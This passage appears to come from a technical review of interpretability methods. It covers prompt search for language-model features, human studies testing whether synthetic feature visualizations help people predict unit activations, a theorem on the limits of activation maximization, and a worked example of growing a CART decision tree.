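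They ran GCG with penalties of four strengths on 50 features, most of them difficult. Stronger penalties led to lower activations. Then three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). GCG's prompts scored about the same with a penalty of λ = 1 as without one, while ADAPT's scored significantly higher. The raters agreed moderately (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.645), and the great majority of prompts that activated a feature more than the strongest corpus example were interpretable.

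This differs from images, where a search without a regularizer yields static. A likely reason is that every token already means something to a reader. If a feature responds to magnets, a reader can still tell from a nonsense string that contains the word "magnetism".

The result counts against only one way of enforcing fluency. ADAPT builds its starting prompts from the model's own predictions, takes about half of its later changes from them, and applies a fluency penalty that grows during the search. This may partly explain its better scores. The raters also saw an explanation of each feature and its corpus examples, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a known pattern. A prompt that revealed a real but undocumented response would have scored badly, and nobody tested whether readers could work out an unknown feature from gibberish.

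### Searching a corpus instead

Most researchers still look for dataset examples by running the model over a large corpus. They often ask another language model to suggest a description of a feature, as *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) notes. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the corpus search the most straightforward method. It also describes a variant that removes words from each passage as long as at least half of the activation remains, which helps separate the words that cause the activation from those around them.

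The main advantage of searching a corpus is that a single pass can find examples for every unit. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, Neuronpedia uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, to find examples for all 24,576 SAE features. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature, so it would need about 23 days on one graphics processor to cover the same number of features.

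For a single unit, however, a targeted search processes far fewer tokens than a corpus search. An EPO run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds and tested roughly 77,000 short prompts, or 0.9 million tokens, while the corpus search for the "example" neuron covered 500 million. A targeted search is therefore useful for quickly inspecting a newly defined direction. It also makes sense for a unit whose triggers may be missing from the corpus.

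EPO is less useful when the text has to be ordinary. Thompson and colleagues also chose random directions in seven layers of Pythia-12B and looked for text that activated them. When they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, searching 100 million tokens of the Pile worked slightly better than EPO. Searching a corpus is also better for finding out how a unit usually behaves.

A targeted search can also answer questions when a corpus has few relevant passages. Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate two features at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and got a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a hero in the films). This doesn't work for every pair of features, since two features that each respond to a different single word can't both be highly active on the same token.

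## Do synthetic images help people predict what a unit will respond to?

A synthetic image can look clear and still give people the wrong idea of a unit, as VITAL's picture of a mushroom did. Asking people how clear an image looks is the simplest way to evaluate it, but having them make a prediction that researchers can check is a stricter test. In the forward-prediction task, a person looks at reference images for a unit, either synthetic images or dataset examples, and then chooses which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The network's activations determine the right answer, so a clear but misleading image will lead to mistakes.

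With this task, researchers also don't need to define what makes a unit interpretable. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) notes that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, and that interpretability depends on human judgment. The paper therefore measures interpretability by the percentage of people who choose the right photograph.

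Guessing gives 50 percent, but people may do better than that without any reference images, because the photographs themselves can contain clues. Barez and colleagues therefore define the utility of an explanation as a difference:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people choose correctly 68 percent of the time with synthetic images and 60 percent without images, the images' utility is 8 percentage points, although 68 percent is 18 points above guessing.

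### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first study to test people's predictions for units inside a network, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They wanted to measure how much the 2017 method's synthetic images help, and included dataset examples only as a simple baseline. Participants saw images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 on one side of the screen and images with the lowest activations on the other. Between them were two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range, and participants chose the one they thought would activate the channel more strongly. After each choice, they learned whether they were right.

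Ten people familiar with this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with dataset examples. When they were right, they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples.

The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 channels, and varied the number of reference images. A year later, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first comparison online with 260 people and a subset of the channels. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

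| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82 | 92 |
| Second, 23 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72 | 91 |
| Second, 23 people | 1 strong | 65 | 73 |
| Online, 260 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65 | 84 |

The best-known result, 82 percent, is also the most favourable to synthetic images. With the same number of reference images but different people and channels, the score was 10 points lower in the second experiment and 17 points lower online. The scores for dataset examples changed much less.

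The 10 experts in the second experiment did not do significantly better than the other 13 participants. Both groups did better with dataset examples than with synthetic images.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic images in publications are unusually good ones. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on these channels. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but it was small and significant when both kinds were analyzed together. With only nine hand-picked channels, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Dataset examples also worked better than synthetic images on the hand-picked channels, so selection can't explain why synthetic images did worse.

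The task arguably favours dataset examples. When they serve as the reference images, both they and the correct answer are photographs that strongly activate the channel, so a person can simply look for a resemblance. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs. This is a good reply if the question is how a unit behaves on photographs, but the task doesn't test whether the synthetic images correctly show what activates a channel most. Those images activated the channels roughly ten times as strongly as the dataset examples did. When the researchers stopped the search at the activation of the dataset examples, the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly any recognizable content.

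Participants were poor judges of how useful the synthetic images were. Before the first experiment, they rated how well the images for three hand-picked channels explained the dataset examples for those channels, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to zero, yet the same people later chose correctly four times out of five. Choosing correctly also doesn't mean that someone could say what the channel detects. When the researchers looked at the trials, they were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph.

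### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs with it. Asking people to choose between two very different photographs barely tests this. Suppose a channel detects tennis balls, but a person believes it detects dogs. Shown a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball and one of an office building, the person will still correctly pick the first as the one that activates the channel more.

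Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16 percent of the image. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, suppose the photograph shows a dog with a ball. If covering the ball reduces the activation from 10 to 3 and covering the dog's back reduces it only to 9, the right answer is the copy with the visible ball. Someone who believes the channel detects dogs may well choose the other one.

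The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1. Five groups of 50 online participants each saw different reference images:

- Nine synthetic images led to 68 percent correct choices.
- Nine dataset examples, a mixture of five dataset examples and four synthetic images, and dataset examples with everything blurred except the most important patch all led to 66 or 67 percent.
- With no reference images, people still chose correctly 60 percent of the time.

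People did significantly better with any of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but the four kinds did not differ significantly from each other. Synthetic images raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, compared with 6 or 7 for the alternatives. This gain is small, and simple rules that ignore the channel also did better than people without references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible was right 63 percent of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area.

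Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers did the whole task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The size of the square is a more serious problem. If the dog holds the ball in its mouth, one square can cover both, and the squares in the two copies can overlap. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. The task may therefore be too coarse to detect some of what people learn from synthetic images about what causes a unit to respond. The study gives no reason to think that people learn more from these images than from dataset examples, but it doesn't rule this out.

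These results all concern the 2017 method. In the MACO study by Fel and colleagues, the newer images helped people more. That study closely followed this covering task, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains, but tested only output classes. The user studies by Görgün and colleagues mainly assessed how easy VITAL's images are to understand. It remains unclear how much newer synthetic images would help with the channels that Borowski and colleagues tested.

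### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

There were reasons to expect newer networks to be easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's, and larger networks have more units, so each unit may have to represent fewer properties. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph task on nine networks. They ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of them passed the quality checks.

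People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network when they saw dataset examples. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than InceptionV1. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller effect of scale. They also couldn't test the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion weights, because its developers hadn't released it.

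Synthetic images were less helpful than dataset examples for all seven networks where the study compared the two. It didn't test synthetic images on the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. For the other networks, the researchers adjusted the search for each unit, since settings that worked for InceptionV1 often failed elsewhere. Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary network of the same design. This makes sense if a search on the resistant network has fewer ways to exploit noise.

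When people saw dataset examples, their confident answers were right more often than their hesitant ones for almost all networks. When they saw synthetic images, this was true for at most two networks, so their confidence was usually not a reliable sign of whether they had understood the unit.

The task so far had been as easy as the researchers could make it, with the strongly activating photograph in each pair taken from the 200 strongest among roughly 1.3 million. For two networks, they repeated the experiment with the same reference images, but with strong photographs from the 99th percentile, a rank of about 13,000, and less extreme weak photographs. People's performance with synthetic images fell almost to guessing. Performance with dataset examples also fell sharply, and fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers didn't test synthetic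 images at those two harder levels because the scores had already been fairly low in the easy version.

The synthetic images hardly helped people recognize photographs at the 99th percentile, even though these activate the unit more than 99 percent of photographs do. This is probably the most important result for anyone who wants to use synthetic images to understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

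The harder task might be unfair if the photographs that activate a unit moderately do so for different reasons than the ones that activate it most. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations of each of 15 units formed a single smooth peak, with no separate group of very strong activations. They concluded that a unit probably behaves similarly across this range. That doesn't follow, because different causes can produce overlapping activations. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 also have a smooth range of activations, but many of their weaker ones come from images that Cammarata didn't label as curves. If the causes do differ, the problem is that the reference images don't show what the unit responds to in most photographs, not that the task is unfair.

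The researchers estimate that testing each of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in experiments like these would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. The score lets researchers compare many more units, but it can only be as informative as the human task it reproduces.

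### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem with the two-photograph task. People can often solve it by elimination, without any idea of what the unit detects. If the weakly activating reference images show corn, and one of the two photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the right answer.

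A follow-up experiment replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, compared with 83 and 80 percent in the original 2023 study. Measured against these baselines, the strongly activating images improved accuracy by 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which puts the transformer ahead. Small differences between networks in the original study therefore mean little.

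Elimination probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of dataset examples over synthetic images. When Borowski and colleagues showed people one strong reference image and no weak ones, dataset examples still led by 8 points. The lead was 19 points in the same experiment when people also saw weak reference images and more strong ones, and elimination may account for part of the difference.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the unit to be active. In the other, they describe in their own words what the unit represents. The study compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and serve as a starting point for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP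 were trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

The units were SAE features from each model's final representation. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to a classifier trained on top of the model, giving 545 to 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw one synthetic image made with MACO, nine dataset examples, and heat maps showing where the feature was active in those examples. Because everyone saw all three aids, the results can't show whether the synthetic image helped, only how well people understood the features with the aids combined.

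The score for a click comes from a heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heat map's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a lower value than the average:

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If 70 percent of the pixels are below the average and a person clicks on a pixel that exceeds 91 percent of the others, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.85. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. However, random clicks would score 0.4 on average in this example, and that figure changes with the share of pixels below the average. People who know nothing about a feature also don't click at random, since they probably prefer the main object. The score therefore doesn't measure utility in the sense of Barez and colleagues, which would require a comparison with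 people who saw no explanation.

The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the relevant parts of the dataset examples, as computed by a version of CLIP. Its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table shows results from about 13,400 responses by 377 people. The click scores are multiplied by 100, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

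| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the classifier of the same size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement, but the size of the gap is less certain. Scoring the same clicks with a different kind of heat map shrank ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model from 6.3 points to 1.4 and put ViT-S behind both CLIP and DINOv3. The choice of features may also have helped the ordinary classifiers, because it favoured features useful for assigning labels, the task those models learned.

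Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the models classify images or divide them into objects. They conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability, but six models are too few to establish this. Even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance at dividing images into objects wasn't significant, so more capable models may well be harder to interpret. The strongest pattern was that people understood features better when the features were active in small, well-defined parts of an image, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicks. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored much higher on clicks than DINOv2.

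Confidence was again a poor guide. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but that model came last on clicks and agreement.

The features were among those that mattered most for a classification, but nobody had to predict the classification itself. Someone who correctly clicks on a turtle's shell knows where one feature is active. To predict whether the classifier will output "mud turtle", they would also need to know how much that feature counts towards the output and what the other features contribute.

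## Do synthetic images show how a network handles ordinary images?

Synthetic images hardly helped people recognize photographs that activate a unit strongly but not extremely. One possible reason is that the network processes a synthetic image differently from a photograph. Both may strongly activate the "crocodile" unit, but through different neurons in earlier layers. The synthetic image would then show a way of activating the unit that contributes little when the network processes a photograph of a crocodile.

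Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the output classes of InceptionV1, where it is obvious which photographs to compare with the synthetic image. The image for the "crocodile" class, for example, can be compared with photographs of crocodiles. Nobody knows for certain which photographs to use for a hidden unit.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Their check measures how similarly two images activate a layer. It ranks the layer's neurons by activation for each image and computes how well the two rankings agree (Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders). The average correlation is r(same) for two photographs of one class, r(different) for photographs of different classes, and r(synthetic) for a synthetic image and a photograph of its class. The layer's score is

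score = (r(synthetic) − r(different)) / (r(same) − r(different))

If the three correlations are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, in that order, the score is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. A score of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

In InceptionV1, the score stays near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rises in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a photograph of a crocodile is no more similar to the synthetic crocodile than to a photograph of a pizza. Comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computation, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes, ten synthetic images for each, and a sample of the possible pairs. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

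The score might be low simply because synthetic images are unlike the training photographs. To test this, the researchers recomputed r(same) and r(different) with photographs from NINCO, which contains none of the classes InceptionV1 learned. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph of its class did. Being unfamiliar to the network is therefore not enough to explain the low score, although synthetic images may be far more unusual than anything in NINCO.

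This is good evidence that InceptionV1 processes the 2017 method's class images differently from ordinary images. The size of the difference is harder to judge because the check treats the same channel at two positions as two separate neurons. Synthetic images often repeat a pattern across the picture, while a photograph usually shows one animal in one place, so some of the difference may come from the layout. Averaging each channel over all positions before ranking would show how much.

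The scale can also exaggerate small differences. In a layer of edge detectors, the responses to two crocodile photographs may be only slightly more similar than the responses to a crocodile and a pizza. If r(same) is 0.11 and r(different) is 0.10, a change of 0.005 in r(synthetic) changes the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap was smaller than 0.01, and they accept that a synthetic image may have unusual low-level details. The low scores in the middle layers are a bigger problem, because an image that shows how the network recognizes crocodiles should produce some of the same complex patterns as a photograph of a crocodile.

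A high score would not prove that an image explains a unit well. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check and still mislead viewers about what the unit detects. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs, but they can be just as ambiguous.

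In ResNet-50, 156 hidden channels (0.69 percent) had zero activation on every photograph in the ImageNet training set. Activation maximization still produces images for them, and in the examples that Geirhos and colleagues show, these look no different from the images for active channels. A clear image therefore doesn't establish that the network uses the channel. InceptionV1 has no such channels, so they can't explain its low scores.

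### Images that take a more natural route

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the same kind of check to a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. The search maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph, h(x) is the list of activations in one of the network's earlier layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search can exaggerate what the unit responds to, but it pays for changing how that layer responds to the image. Ordinary synthetic images again did badly on the check. The accentuated photographs resembled other photographs of the class even more than those photographs resembled each other. Without the penalty, they drifted towards ordinary synthetic images.

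The good result partly follows from the method, because the penalty favors similar activations in one layer and the check measures similar activations in every layer. Scoring higher than real photographs also isn't necessarily an advantage, because photographs of a class vary, and an image that exaggerates what they have in common can be closer to all of them than they are to each other.

An accentuated photograph can also mislead. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the search added bus features, although "school bus" was among the classes that the iguana inhibited most. They therefore recommend showing only the changes in regions that a saliency map marks as important. In a test with photographs that activate a unit for unusual reasons, people predicted the unit's response correctly 58.4 percent of the time with accentuated photographs, 55.9 percent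 with dataset examples and 50.3 percent with no explanation. The gap between the two kinds of explanation is smaller than their standard errors of about 5 points each.

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, also keeps activations close to those of real images by matching their distributions in several layers. They mapped ResNet-50's next-to-last-layer activations for images of five dog breeds in two dimensions. VITAL's images were in the middle of the photographs of each breed, while images from the 2017 method were together at one point, away from all the photographs. The map covers only a late layer, so it doesn't show that the middle layers process VITAL's images as they do photographs. But it suggests that the older images may be unusual even in ResNet-50's late layers, whereas in InceptionV1 the scores had improved in late layers.

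A realistic synthetic image can activate a class unit about as strongly as a photograph does. *CoSy* (2024) compared real photographs with realistic pictures from a text-to-image generator, using 50 classes for each classifier and 50 images of each kind per class. The class units responded almost equally to both, with slightly higher activations for the generated pictures. But the comparison covered only the final activation, and two images can reach the same final activation through different processing earlier in the network.

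Measuring similarity also can't establish which of the differing activations matter for the output. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, added an intervention to deal with this problem in a study of saliency maps. A common test of such a map restores the pixels of a blanked-out photograph, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and measures how quickly the network becomes confident in its original answer. Zhang and McMillan optimized maps to do as well as possible on this test. Then they repeated it with some of the network's channels silenced:

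1. Run the original photograph through the network and record the probability of its answer.
2. Silence the channel in a late layer whose loss reduces this probability most.
3. Continue with further channels until the probability has fallen below half its original value.
4. Keep these channels silent and repeat the test of the saliency map.

In VGG16 and ResNet-50, the optimized maps kept about 79 to 82 percent of their score, so the restored pixels were producing the right answer mostly without the channels that had supported it in the full photograph. When Zhang and McMillan blocked changes that moved the network's activations away from their original values, the score depended on those channels again.

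The same intervention would also be useful in the check for synthetic images. A researcher could find the channels that support "crocodile" in photographs, silence them, and see whether the synthetic crocodile still excites the class unit. If it did, the unusual route would clearly affect the output.

Researchers also mean different things when they call a visualization faithful. Zhou and colleagues call it faithful if its images strongly activate the feature, a condition that static from an unregularized search meets very well. Zhang and McMillan distinguish control over the output from "internal faithfulness", which requires the output to depend on the same internal calculation as before. Only internal faithfulness supports a claim about how a network handles ordinary images.

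### What the highest point reveals about the rest

A better search might produce images that the network processes as it does natural ones, but it would still look only for the image that activates a unit most. Researchers sometimes also look for the image that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues proved that even if both searches worked perfectly, their results would not let anyone reliably predict the unit's activation on other images without already knowing a lot about the function that maps images to activations.

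Suppose an image is a single number x between 0 and 1, and three units have the activations x, x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. All three have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so a perfect search would return the same two inputs for each unit. But at x = 0.5, their activations are 0.5, about 0.001 and about 0.999. The second unit is almost inactive for most inputs and has an average activation of 0.09, while the third averages 0.91.

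The theorem covers inputs of any size whose values lie between 0 and 1. A perfect pair of searches for a function f returns four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and the activations themselves. A decoder D is any rule, including a person's judgment, that turns Φ(f) into a prediction of the activation for every input. One simple decoder always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max, so its error is never larger than (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every D and every f, there is another function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) such that

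max |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2, with the maximum taken over all inputs x

The proof constructs two functions that have the same extremes but differ by the full range at some input. For inputs between 0 and 1, a simple pair is

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1. The second rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. A decoder receives the same information about both, so it has to make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, the correct values are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

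Each of these functions needs only one neuron of the common kind that outputs zero for negative sums, so restricting the theorem to neural networks doesn't weaken it. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either, because each function is the best fit to some set of training data. The table summarizes what Geirhos and colleagues proved for different kinds of prior knowledge. "No" means that nobody can guarantee a correct prediction, though a prediction may still be correct.

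| What is known about the function | Can its values be predicted, exactly or to any chosen accuracy? | Is it possible to tell whether a value is closer to the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
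| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on steepness helps because the function then can't rise suddenly. If a function goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1.2, its value must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at x = 0.5, and at least 0.88 at x = 0.9. With a limit of 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible, and the value at x = 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1. Image classifiers can be very steep, as adversarial examples show. Training a network to resist such examples tends to make it less steep, which may be one reason people found synthetic images more helpful for a network trained this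 way.

It is more surprising that weighted sums are a problem. Suppose that a unit looks at two pixels and has the activation

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)(1 − x₂)

with a between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of a, the best image has a white first pixel and a black second one, and the worst image has the reverse. If both pixels are white, the activation equals a, so it could be 0.9 or 0.1. The best image shows that the unit prefers this contrast, but not how much each pixel matters.

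If the search limits the image's length as a vector instead of each pixel's value, the best image for a weighted sum of the pixels is a scaled copy of the weights, so it shows how much each pixel matters. But this works only if the researcher already knows that the unit computes such a sum, and a unit deep inside a network does not compute one.

Some neurons respond most strongly to one kind of image and more weakly to others. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides each neuron's activations into eight equal ranges and records which kinds of image fall into each. For neuron 136 in one image network, the highest range contained mostly snow-related images, but the lower ranges contained many images of dogs, which someone who looked only at the highest range would miss.

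*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a test of whether later layers use a neuron's lower activations. Researchers removed one range of activations at a time from the last layer before the classifier and measured how the predictions changed. They concluded that networks use a neuron's activations at all levels, although some ranges mattered less than others.

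### Worst cases and real units

The theorem shows that a misleading unit is always possible, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open, since answering it would require a detailed understanding of which functions training on real data produces. Misleading units are still plausible because, as they point out, their counterexamples are very simple functions that networks could easily learn.

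People can predict a unit's response from synthetic images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit a particular unit. For every unit where it works, there is another possible unit with the same synthetic images whose response the same person would predict wrongly. They add that nobody currently knows how to tell the two cases apart in advance.

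This answers the apparent contradiction correctly, but it understates what the experiments show. A unit's misleading counterpart only has to be possible, and it may never occur in a trained network. People did better than chance on average across hundreds of randomly chosen units, so units that people can interpret must be fairly common in the tested networks. But this result applies mainly to photographs from the extremes of a unit's range, as one would expect if a unit's peak reveals little about its middle range.

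The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using human prediction scores from an earlier study. They started a search from each of the 20 photographs that activated a unit most and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. If a unit computed a simple weighted sum, the gradient would not turn at all. People scored higher on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search (a correlation of −0.36). The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and another measure, the distance between the search's path and a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The one clear correlation among several measures could also be a coincidence.

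### Exploring and confirming

On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using activation maximization to explore and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. A researcher can look at a picture for ideas about what a unit might respond to, but confirming an idea requires a test that could show it to be wrong. A misleading picture does limited damage during exploration because a later test can expose the mistake, which would go undetected if the picture were the final evidence.

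Researchers studying curve neurons in InceptionV1 formed a hypothesis from synthetic images, then tested it with photographs, drawn curves and the network's weights. Shinkle and Lescroart likewise tested their synthetic images in new brain scans. Some of the predicted differences were not statistically significant, which they could not have learned from the images alone.

Dataset examples can suggest hypotheses too, and they were usually more helpful in the prediction experiments. Synthetic images are most useful for exploration when they show something that nobody thought to look for, such as the arms attached to the dumbbells. *Sparks of Explainability* says this helps protect against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what fits one's expectations, and recommends using synthetic images together with other methods. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining them with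 other evidence, including dataset examples, and running the layer-by-layer check on any new method.

The distinction matters even more when the person inspecting a network didn't train it. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can alter a network so that its synthetic images no longer reflect its behaviour on ordinary inputs, while its accuracy hardly changes. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, therefore can't rely on these images to rule out a hidden fault. Adding dataset examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too. An auditor also needs to test the network's behaviour directly, on inputs that its developer didn't choose.

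## How is a decision tree drawn, and what can be read from the drawing?

Unlike a synthetic image, a drawing of a decision tree covers every input the model could receive, but it doesn't show why the tree uses these tests and not others. An algorithm chose the tests by comparing many alternatives on one set of data, and several common mistakes in reading trees come from overlooking how they were chosen.

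### How an algorithm grows a tree

The best-known procedure is CART, which Breiman, Friedman and colleagues (1984) presented in the book *Classification and Regression Trees*. It starts with all the training examples in one group, divides them in two with a single test, and then does the same to each new group. According to Loh's *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (2014), CART searches for splits much as the first such algorithm did in 1963, but it has a better way of deciding how large the tree should be.

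Suppose a doctor has the records of ten patients, five of whom are ill:

| Blood pressure | Age | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 34 | healthy |
| 118 | 61 | healthy |
| 124 | 43 | healthy |
| 130 | 58 | healthy |
| 140 | 52 | ill |
| 146 | 66 | ill |
| 151 | 54 | ill |
| 155 | 38 | healthy |
| 163 | 71 | ill |
| 170 | 57 | ill |

A candidate split on a numerical variable is a threshold. If the patients have ten different blood pressures and ten different ages, each variable can be split in nine places, so the algorithm has 18 candidates. A variable with m unordered categories has 2^(m−1) − 1 candidate splits, one for each way of dividing the categories into two sets. That gives 7 for the four main blood groups and 511 for a variable with ten categories.

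To compare the candidates, CART measures how mixed each group is. The usual measure is the Gini impurity:

G = 1 − Σ p(k)², with the sum running over all classes k

Here p(k) is the share of the group that belongs to class k. The impurity is 0 if everyone in the group belongs to the same class. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally common. The ten patients therefore start with an impurity of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5.

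The best candidate is a blood pressure of 135, halfway between 130 and 140. The low group contains four patients, all healthy, so its impurity is 0. The high group contains six patients, five of them ill, so its impurity is 1 − (5/6)² − (1/6)² = 0.278. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167. The best threshold for age, 47.5, puts three healthy patients in one group and two healthy and five ill patients in the other, for a weighted average of 0.286. So the algorithm splits on blood pressure.

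The low group needs no further test. In the high group, an age threshold of 45 separates the healthy 38-year-old from the five ill patients, who are between 52 and 71. All three leaves are now pure, and the tree is complete:

```
blood pressure 135 or lower?    10 patients, 5 ill
  yes: predict healthy           4 patients, 0 ill
  no:  age 45 or lower?          6 patients, 5 ill
         yes: predict healthy    1 patient,  0 ill
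         no:  predict ill        5 patients, 5 ill
```

A new 60-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 150 fails the first test, then fails the test on age, and gets the prediction "ill". A 40-year-old with the same blood pressure gets the prediction "healthy".

The search is greedy, meaning the algorithm always takes the split that gives the largest immediate improvement. It doesn't check whether a weaker split would allow better ones further down.

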